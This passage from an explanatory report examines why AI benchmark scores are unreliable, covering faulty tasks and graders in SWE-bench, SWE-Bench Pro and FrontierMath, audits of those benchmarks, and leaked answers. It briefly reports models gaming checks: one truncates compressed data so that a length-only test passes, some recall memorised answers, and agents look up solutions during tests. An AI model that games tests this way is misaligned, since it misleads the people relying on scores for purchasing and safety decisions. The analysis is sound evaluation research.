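# Why AI companies say their own benchmark scores are unreliable, and what could make them trustworthy

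## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI model's answers. The tasks may be exam questions with known answers, bugs to fix in real software, or jobs to carry out on the web. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of its benchmark scores, often alongside competitors' scores, and most readers assume that the model with the higher score is better. In 2025 and 2026, several of these companies and some of the people who maintain the tests said publicly that such scores are misleading.

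### From a bug report to a score

*SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, introduced the best-known programming benchmark, which has the same name. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular open-source Python projects. A pull request often addresses an "issue", which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. The researchers kept the pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

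One of them comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a good task. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The model under test receives this report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the repair. It has to find the fault and write a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. Across SWE-bench, the average report is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, of which the human repair changed about 33.

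The grader, which decides whether an answer passes, is here a set of software tests that the model never sees. Some of them fail on the faulty code and should pass once the fault is fixed. In the SymPy case, one such test feeds kernS the same text and checks that the right formula comes back. The rest, a median of 51 per task, passed before the repair and must still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Jimenez and colleagues describe a near miss in Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation. Their own model, SWE-Llama, edited the right function but wrote it as though a certain setting were always on, so it failed a test with that setting off.

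A model's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves, usually with one attempt at each. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, had a pass rate of 1.96%. Most of the SWE-bench scores that companies have advertised since come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the benchmark's creators.

Running a model on such a test requires a harness, the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools, handles memory and retries, and sets limits. In 2023 the harness was a simple search program that chose which files the model would read. Later harnesses let the model look through the code, run it and revise the patch over many steps, so people now call SWE-bench an agentic benchmark.

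Pass rates appear on leaderboards, public tables that rank models by benchmark score or, in some cases, by users' votes. Some leaderboards belong to third-party evaluators, organisations that test a model but are neither its developer nor controlled by its developer. One such evaluator is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a ranking on a harder successor to SWE-bench, with the same set-up for every model. By contrast, the company selling a model has usually run the tests reported in its launch table.

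### Who relies on the scores

Companies that buy AI use scores as a first filter. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that buyers increasingly consult outside rankings to narrow the field, then run their own trials. One respondent said, "you still need to assess yourself." This is a fairly sensible way to use scores that may be unreliable. Ganhotra (2026) is more concerned in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writing that by early 2026 SWE-bench Verified scores had become a fixture of launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings, and that the trade press reported them as proof that a model was ready for business. Investors read the same posts and press coverage, but there is much less evidence about how much weight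 they give scores than there is for buyers.

AI companies also use test scores in their own safety decisions, where an error can do more harm than a bad purchase. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research itself. Before releasing any model that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. The company sets an "indicative threshold" for these tests in advance, a level of performance suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results with other evidence. The group can conclude that the model falls short of the threshold, ask for deeper study, or recommend safeguards. OpenAI commits not to release a model with "High" capability until safeguards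 have sufficiently reduced the risk, and for "Critical" capability it requires safeguards during development as well.

In August 2026, internal tests of an upcoming model, Astra, and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company therefore tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

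A fault that lowers a benchmark score embarrasses a company's sales department, but it is dangerous for the safety team, because the company may release a capable model with too few safeguards. This safety concern led to OpenAI's first effort to clean up SWE-bench. In 2024 the company used the benchmark to track how well models could act on their own, and found that impossible tasks made them look weaker than they were. OpenAI also treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, since better tools may reveal more ability later.

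### Six premises

In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Marie (2026) observed in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that someone looking only at the published scores might conclude that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie did not accept that conclusion, mainly because the companies had disclosed so little about how they ran the tests.

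The step from "model A scores higher than model B" to "A is more capable than B" is so short that it hardly looks like an argument. It is one, though, and it needs at least six premises:

1. *The tasks and the grader are sound.* A model that does the job properly passes, and a model that does not do it fails.
2. *The answers had not leaked.* Contamination is a model's access to test tasks or answers, in training or during the test, that lets it score without the ability in question. SWE-bench is exposed to this by design, since its tasks and their human solutions sit on the public internet, where companies gather training data.
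3. *Both models worked under comparable conditions that brought out their ability.* The effort to bring out a model's full ability, through instructions, tools, computing budget or extra training, goes by the name of elicitation. It can matter more than the choice of model: on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.
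4. *The gap exceeds chance.* A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. On a test of 500 tasks, a lead of one percentage point amounts to five tasks.
5. *Nobody picked the published results for being favourable.* If companies can enter dozens of trial models on a leaderboard and keep the best, the developer Simon Willison remarked of one vote-based ranking, it is no surprise to find them at the top.
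6. *The test still has room at the top and measures the ability in its name.* Near the ceiling a benchmark reaches saturation: the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, is a separate worry. "Software engineering" covers a good deal more than repairs to 12 Python projects.

These premises can fail in ways that affect scores and rankings differently. A task that no model can pass lowers every score but may not change the models' ranking. A leaked answer raises the scores of only the models exposed to it, and a poor harness can lower one model's score without affecting another's. A fault can therefore invalidate the claim "this model solves 70% of real bugs" without invalidating the claim "this model is better than that one". Leaked answers or a poor harness can also make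 a ranking worthless even when the tasks themselves are flawless.

People outside the companies share all of these worries, which go back more than two years. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) draws on around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the limits of benchmarking. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity, recommends, among other things, that test makers prepare for contamination, use statistics when they compare models, and justify the link between the test and the ability it is meant to measure.

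### Early warnings from inside the industry

Anthropic made several of these points in October 2023, when MMLU was among the most widely used tests of general knowledge. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. It is easy to grade, but Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) lists four problems with it. The questions had probably appeared in models' training data. Trivial formatting changes, such as writing (1) instead of (A), could shift accuracy by about 5%. Labs ran the test in different ways, including some they knew would raise scores. Some questions had a wrong answer in the key, or no answer at all.

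In the same post, Anthropic admits that it at first misread one of its own results. It had run its models on BBQ, a test of social bias on which zero means no bias, and some of them scored zero. The staff were pleased until a colleague who had helped build BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions. The models were not, so the score showed nothing about their fairness, even though the grader had worked as intended. Anthropic had a policy aim in publishing this, since it ends the post by asking governments to fund research on evaluation, but a company gains little by inventing such a mistake.

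In early March 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left the company, spoke of a crisis in evaluation. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, he complained that MMLU, SWE-bench and the vote-based ranking Chatbot Arena had each either stopped being useful or become a target for gaming. In December, his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) called training on the test set "a new art form" and explained how it works. Laboratories now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and benchmarks are by construction made of such tasks. A team can therefore build similar practice tasks and train a model on them until it does well on the benchmark, without using the test itself.

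### What an admission is worth

A company's statement that its own benchmark scores are unreliable looks like strong evidence because it seems to go against the company's interest, and sometimes it does. How much to trust the statement depends on what the company measured, whether anyone else can check it, and who benefits from it.

A formal retraction carries the most weight, because the organisation withdraws something it had told others to believe. OpenAI has issued two. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) ended OpenAI's use of that test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Both rest on audits with a stated method, and the second concedes that the advice in the first was bad. But a retraction can harm the organisation that makes it and still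 serve its interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed to a possible strategic motive, since leaked answers can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI published its findings without the verdicts on individual tasks. The findings therefore lack an audit trail, the published records that would let an outsider check how a score arose and how the benchmark was reviewed.

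OpenAI had done better in 2024, when it corrected SWE-bench to produce SWE-bench Verified. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three people judging each task and the harshest verdict deciding. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI itself considered likely to be too many. OpenAI had an interest in the new test's survival as its keeper, and it also competed on the test. The best score of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the old set to 33.2% on the new one. To check whether it had simply made the test easier, OpenAI compared tasks of equal difficulty. Pass rates rose within the difficulty levels, most clearly in the two easiest, as one would expect if impossible tasks had been removed. That does not prove the selection was neutral, but OpenAI released the developers' annotations, so anyone who doubts it can check them.

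In a measured disclosure, a company keeps the score but quantifies a flaw in it. Anthropic's 5% figure for the effect of format changes is an early example, and its later study of how hardware affects coding scores is another. The same questions apply to these figures as to the score itself (how many tasks, how many runs, which model?). Companies can have mixed motives here too, because one that trails by two points benefits from showing that a two-point gap means little.

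Footnotes to launch tables offer much less. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro carried an asterisk about "evidence of memorization", and Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a footnote saying that its screens for memorisation had flagged some problems. Such a footnote shows that the company knew of the fault, but readers may still not know how large the fault is. The headline number also stays the same, so the company benefits from both its candour and the score.

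Other evidence comes from people who have left the companies, such as a departing scientist's comment on Meta's Llama 4 models and, more loosely, Karpathy's remarks. A former insider knows how the work is done and no longer answers to the employer, but may bear a grudge or have a new venture to promote, and seldom gives figures. Karpathy's account of training around the test is plausible and explains a lot, but in the passage on benchmarks Karpathy names no laboratory and gives no measurement, so the account is better treated as a lead than as a finding.

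Companies' admissions of flaws can also be exaggerated when others report them. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's figure applies only to the 138 tasks it audited, which it chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently. About 82 of those tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could well be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, but 59.4% is not an estimate of it.

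## Faulty tasks and faulty grading

A benchmark score means little unless a capable model can solve the tasks as written and the grader can recognise a solution. In 2026, auditors reported serious faults in roughly 30% of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark and 42% of those in a leading mathematics benchmark. Depending on the fault, models can look worse or better than they are.

### How a task goes wrong

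In SWE-bench and benchmarks modeled on it, the hidden tests often don't match the bug report, because the developer wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others.

An *overly strict test* rejects a correct solution over a detail the task didn't specify. OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. In the task pylint-4551, a user reports that Pylint's diagram-drawing program ignores type hints, which are notes that record what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this added a function named get_annotation. The hidden tests start by importing a function of that name, but the bug report never mentions it. A model that fixes the diagrams but gives its function a different name fails at the import, before any test checks a diagram.

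Other tasks have *unstated requirements*. The task sympy-18199 concerns a SymPy function that solves xⁿ = a mod p, meaning it finds each x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The model sees only this report, but the hidden tests also cover two other reported problems with the function, which the developer fixed in the same pull request. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The line between this fault and a strict test is blurry, since nobody told the model about get_annotation either. Roughly, a strict test rejects the way a model did the requested work, while a test with unstated requirements checks for additional work that nobody requested.

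A *misleading prompt* is worse, because the instructions contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose prompt called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Benchmarks with an answer key can also have wrong reference answers, or a grader that rejects correct answers written in a different form. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) mentions a question whose answer was "$5", where the grader marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong.

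These faults all lower scores by failing good work, but *low-coverage tests* raise them, because they check only part of what the task requires. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program had to compress its data and the tests compared only the length of the result. One model cut the end off its compressed data to make it shorter, and it passed even though what remained was no longer a valid compressed file.

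Auditors can prove that a test is too lenient much more easily than they can prove it is too strict. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that one wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a patch that fails doesn't prove the test is too strict, because the patch may be wrong. Somebody has to judge whether an informally worded bug report allowed the patch's solution. Most of the evidence on strict tests therefore comes from panels of engineers, and more recently from AI models doing the same work.

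### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had run o3 on every task 64 times, and at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Another team checked every fault the engineers flagged. The reviewers found about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) faulty. About 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for unstated requirements, and 7 had other problems.

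If nobody can solve the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a model could legitimately solve at most 418 of the 500, or just under 84%. The best model scored 80.9%, so better programming could add fewer than three of the remaining 19 points. This limit is approximate, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model may guess what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the answers had leaked.

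The share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark must be well below 59.4%, because faults that make a task nearly impossible cause models to fail it, so faulty tasks are overrepresented in any sample of failures. If 59.4% of the whole benchmark were faulty, that would be 297 tasks, and a model scoring 80.9% would have had to pass about 200 of them. Aggarwal and Hu measured this overrepresentation by having two AI models judge all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. The models flagged 23% of all tasks, but 85% of those that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved and only 5% of those that at least nine in ten had solved.

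That is still well above what people had believed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's audit started from tasks that a model had failed, so it was bound to miss most of the tasks whose tests let wrong answers through.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

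As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, which also sells evaluation services to AI laboratories. The benchmark's tasks are longer and were supposed to be more realistic. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, opened each project's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken,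 or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. This time it named no replacement and instead asked experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch.

Both counts omit any fault that the filter missed, because the 445 tasks it let through got no deeper review. The engineers first formed a judgement from the task itself, but they could then consult the filter's analysis, which may have made some of them more likely to call a task "broken".

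### How models pass broken tasks

The top model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks, although only about 70% of the benchmark's tasks appear to be sound. The agent-assisted review found no fault with 531 tasks, and the engineers found none with 482. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

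Part of the explanation is that "broken" tasks include those with tests that are too easy to pass, a problem called low coverage. The reviewing agents named it as the most common issue in 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%, about 69. Both numbers are smaller than the number of broken tasks the model must have passed, so it must have passed some for other reasons.

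A model may pass an overly strict test by guessing its unstated requirements. Such a test rejects only some correct solutions, and a model that follows a project's habits will often choose the same name or error message as the original developer. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 submissions on SWE-bench Verified solved, on average, 31% of the tasks flagged as too strict and 88% of the others. A model may also have seen the original repair, either in training or in a copy left in the test environment. It could then meet the unstated requirements, and might even have an advantage over a model that hadn't seen the repair. It's also possible that reviewers flagged some tasks that were fair.

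A model may pass a broken task through good work, a lucky guess or a remembered answer, and the total score counts all three the same way. Nobody can therefore correct a score by subtracting the broken tasks, or treat the share of sound tasks as the highest possible score.

### Whether OpenAI's motives matter

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-Bench Pro. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit, dated July 8, came out the same week as OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, accused OpenAI of a double standard, since Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken it. OpenAI's products had also done poorly on the test. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests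 in an index kept by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. When the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76.

Artificial Analysis made that replacement three weeks before OpenAI's audit, however, and did so because some models had copied the answers. Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit.

Ganhotra's criticism that both audits lack an audit trail is more serious. Without OpenAI's verdicts on individual tasks, nobody can read the 200 or 249 tasks and check whether they agree. The remaining way to test OpenAI's estimate is to compare it with other people's audits of the same benchmarks.

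| Benchmark | Auditor | What they examined | Tasks judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, engineers | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 82 (16% of all 500) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu, AI judges | All 500, for strict tests only | 117 (23%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, AI agents and a researcher | 286 flagged tasks | 200 (27% of all 731) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, engineers | 286 flagged tasks | 249 (34% of all 731) |
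| SWE-Bench Pro | Aggarwal and Hu, AI judges | All 731, for strict tests only | 258 (35%) |

Other checks also found problems in SWE-Bench Pro. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a project that needed reliable tests for a different purpose, used an AI model to score the quality of each task's tests, and only 461 of the 731 tasks reached its threshold. Another group, whose work Aggarwal and Hu used, gathered 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, including 75 whose tests were too narrow.

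The start-up Datacurve had published an audit in late May, about six weeks before OpenAI published its own. As VentureBeat reported, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and asked an AI judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's grader had rejected correct work in 24% of cases and accepted wrong work in 8.5%. The sample was small, and Datacurve had a commercial interest at least as strong as OpenAI's, because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. By the same method, it found error rates of 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's grader.

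Any of these auditors could be biased, and most relied on AI judges that may make the same mistakes. But the auditors had different interests and used different methods, and OpenAI's figure is not the highest, so a large minority of SWE-Bench Pro is probably faulty. The exact figure of 30% is much less certain, because it depends on how a reviewer distinguishes a hard task from an unfair one.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

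Epoch AI had the same trouble with its own test, FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model works with a Python tool and submits a short program that returns its answer, which earns one point if correct and nothing otherwise. Good reasoning earns no credit, so if the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets zero.

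On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before it changed any scores. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version came a month later, with corrections to 123 problems in the three lower tiers and 12 in Tier 4, the research-level set. Epoch dropped another 5 and 7 problems, respectively. In total, it corrected or dropped 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), more than the initial review had flagged. Errors were no more common in Tier 4 than in the lower tiers (38% against 43%), but Epoch dropped 7 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 300 below it.

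backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose for all models after the corrections, while their ranking stayed broadly similar. This would be expected if most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

Expert vetting did not prevent any of this, possibly because the problems are so hard. To be certain of an answer, a reviewer has to solve the problem, which can take days, and few people could do it at all. Epoch deserves some credit for how it handled the discovery. It warned users before it had the final count, repaired what it could, kept the old version available and listed in a changelog how many problems it had altered. OpenAI, in contrast, told people to stop using SWE-Bench Pro and left the repairs to others.

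### AI models as auditors

AI models did much of the searching for faults in both the FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro audits, partly because they cost less than human reviewers. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) estimates that human review of a coding task takes about an hour and costs about $100. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check 50 complex biology tasks for less than $15 in total.

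Their tool, BenchGuard, gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment, and asks it to look for contradictions. It found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. One task told the model to analyse one recording of heartbeats, but the reference solution used a different file. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched the list for the drugs' ordinary names. Annotators and nine subject experts had already reviewed the benchmark in several rounds. Tu and colleagues suspect that people who know a task's intended solution stop noticing what the instructions leave out, which would also explain why more expert review does not necessarily help.

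Researchers at Stanford used a simpler, statistical method. They looked for questions that an unusual number of models got wrong, then had a language model explain what the flaw might be before a person checked. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of the flagged questions across nine benchmarks had real flaws. Like OpenAI's first audit, this method depends on models failing, so it is poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient.

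*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest search for faulty tasks so far. An AI auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%). It was highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), which is worrying because these are the behaviours developers most need to measure correctly. The auditor independently flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199.

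The figure of a quarter of all tasks is a machine's estimate, not a confirmed count, and an automated auditor can miss faults or report ones that don't exist. Wang and colleagues compared the auditor's findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had set out to fix themselves. The auditor had found 14 of them, or 17 with partial matches. Of its findings in that comparison, 58% clearly matched one of the maintainers' fixes. Its true precision is higher, since the maintainers had not caught every fault either. Aggarwal and Hu, citing another study, add that an auditor may flag the right task for the wrong reason. Counting every such flag as a success can overstate the auditor's detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

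Aggarwal and Hu took more care than most to measure their judges' errors. They showed two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, only the bug report and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable repair would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The OpenAI model alone would have wrongly flagged 18% of the sound ones. If the method's error rates held for all of SWE-bench Verified, the misses and false alarms would roughly cancel out, and the 23% estimate would be about right. But those rates were measured on clear-cut cases, and borderline tasks are presumably harder to judge.

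The two researchers then tested the flags in practice. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed a flagged task only on the tests for the new behaviour, and had an AI model loosen any requirements in those tests that went beyond the bug report. They kept a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the developer's own repair still passed. With the loosened tests, 61% of the failed patches passed. This does not prove those patches correct, because looser tests also let more bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests also passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, the typical leading submission would gain 45 of the 500 tasks, or nine percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

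Yao and colleagues looked for the opposite error, incorrect patches that pass. Their AI auditor studies a patch that has passed, guesses which requirement it may violate, and writes a new test for that requirement. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it, the model's patch fails it, and a second AI agent agrees that the instructions called for the behaviour being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing patches failed such a test, which lowered its score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro, 29.2% failed, and the score fell from 51.4% to 36.4%. So on SWE-bench Verified, overly strict tests may lower a score by up to nine points, while lenient ones raise it by about six. A published score could be close to correct only because these errors offset each other.

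The result for DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, is harder to explain. Datacurve had reported that its grader accepted wrong work in 0.3% of cases, but Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passes they examined, which is about 20% of all attempts. The two audits covered different runs, but that cannot account for a gap this large. The gap more likely reflects how hard each auditor looked for faults. Datacurve's judge assessed whether a patch solved the problem, whereas Yao and colleagues' auditor kept running new tests on each patch until it found a weakness or stopped trying. Many repairs that human developers routinely accept might fail such testing. A grader's error rate therefore depends on the standard of correctness chosen, and the two groups chose very different ones.

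AI auditors and human reviewers do not always agree on which tasks are faulty. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers judged more tasks faulty than the AI agents did, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were conservative. The agents may instead have been better informed, because they could search a project's code for conventions that settle an ambiguity, while the engineers began with only the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution. In another case, the AI was plainly too lenient. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes a task, django-15869, that asked for a warning that a feature was being phased out. The tests required the developer's exact wording, which the task did not give. Human annotators called the tests inadequate, but an AI model called them adequate until the researchers gave it lessons drawn from earlier human judgements.

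The four sound tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges wrongly flagged show the opposite case. Human annotators had cleared all four, and nearly every leading model had passed them. The judges objected that the tests required, for example, one particular order for a list or one exact error message. They were right in principle, since a reasonable programmer could have chosen differently, but hardly any model did.

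## Answers that leaked before or during the test

One of the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved on SWE-bench Verified was django-14725, a task from the web framework Django. The hidden tests use an option named edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had gained such an option around version 4.1 or 4.2, that it would add the option, and that hidden tests would check for new behaviour. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes, which publicly summarise the changes in each version.

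It is hard to say that anyone cheated, because a good Django programmer might have read the same release notes. But an equally skilled model that hadn't read them would probably have failed.

### Four ways to know an answer

OpenAI compares contamination to showing students the exam in advance. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw it. People use "contamination" for several different things, though, and who is to blame depends on which one they mean.

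A model may have *memorised the answer* and write it out. The model can hardly be cheating, since it can't choose to forget what it learned in training. Its developer is cheating if it trained on the test deliberately, and careless if it never checked. A developer can also train on SWE-bench answers unintentionally. Django's current code contains the repairs that SWE-bench tests, so a company that trains a coding model on open-source software will train it on many of the answers.

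*Related material*, such as release notes or a discussion of the bug, gives a model part of the answer. This isn't cheating, and a company that uses Django would want its model to know the release notes. But the benchmark presents an old bug as if it were new. A newly reported bug has no release notes describing its fix, so the score overstates how well the model would handle new bugs.

Karpathy described *practice on the same type of task*, in which a team builds tasks that resemble the benchmark's and trains a model on them. The team doesn't train the model on the test itself, so this doesn't count as contamination, and no rule forbids it. Students who work through old exam papers aren't cheating either. The company misleads people only if it presents the resulting score as evidence of a broader ability.

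Finally, a model with tools may *find the answer while the test is running*, in a stray file or on the web. This is the only case in which the model can cheat, and whether it has cheated depends on what the instructions allowed. Programmers often look through a project's history before they fix a bug, so testers who leave the solution there are partly to blame if a model finds it.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* has unusually clear rules on agents that look up answers. On its test of command-line work, an agent may install software and read documentation. It gets no credit if it obtained the solution or the expected output from elsewhere, even if it reworded the answer and also did real work. An agent that looks for the solution, doesn't find it and then solves the task itself still gets credit. This is the right rule for measuring skill, but for measuring honesty,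 a failed search would matter as much as a successful one.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect a leak is to search the training data for text from the test. Only the developer can do this, because the leading companies keep their training data private. Anthropic explained its procedure in the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic dropped every document that contained exact matches for at least five question-and-answer pairs from a test. This works well for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, but it misses web pages that quote only one or two questions. Longer tasks rarely appear whole in a document, so for those Anthropic used approximate matching. It cut the documents and the tests into overlapping runs of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and dropped any document that overlapped a test by more than 40%. Rephrasing defeats this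 method, because changing one word in every 20 breaks nearly every run. Translation defeats it too, because a translated test shares almost no runs with the original.

Some test makers also mark their files with a canary string, an arbitrary sequence of characters that developers can search for to exclude those files from training data. This works only if developers cooperate and the string stays with the text, and people who paste a question into a forum usually leave the string out. Canary strings also don't protect SWE-bench's answers, because the programmers who repaired Django weren't writing a test and had no reason to mark their code. Agents that can search the web can also use a canary string to find a copy of the test, and Artificial Analysis tells its AI judge to watch for such searches.

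Anthropic found that its own filters had failed on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One question asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, with the answer given as the sum of the fraction's numerator and denominator in lowest terms. Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768, but then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded. This gave 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671. The model wrote that the sum was 237, which is the right answer because the correct fraction reduces to 109/128. Nothing in its working led to 237, so it had almost certainly remembered the answer.

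Anthropic investigated and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models still in the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025 and warns that contamination may have inflated it. The competition took place in February 2025, and the model's public web data ran to May of that year.

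Anthropic also searched by hand and reported little contamination for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Nobody outside the company can check this, though its frankness about AIME makes the claim easier to believe. A clean result may not be possible for SWE-bench, because the current versions of Django, SymPy and the other projects it uses contain the answers. A developer who removed all that code from the training data would end up with a worse programming model.

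### Asking the model what it remembers

Someone who can't search a model's training data can still check for leaked answers by prompting the model. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task.

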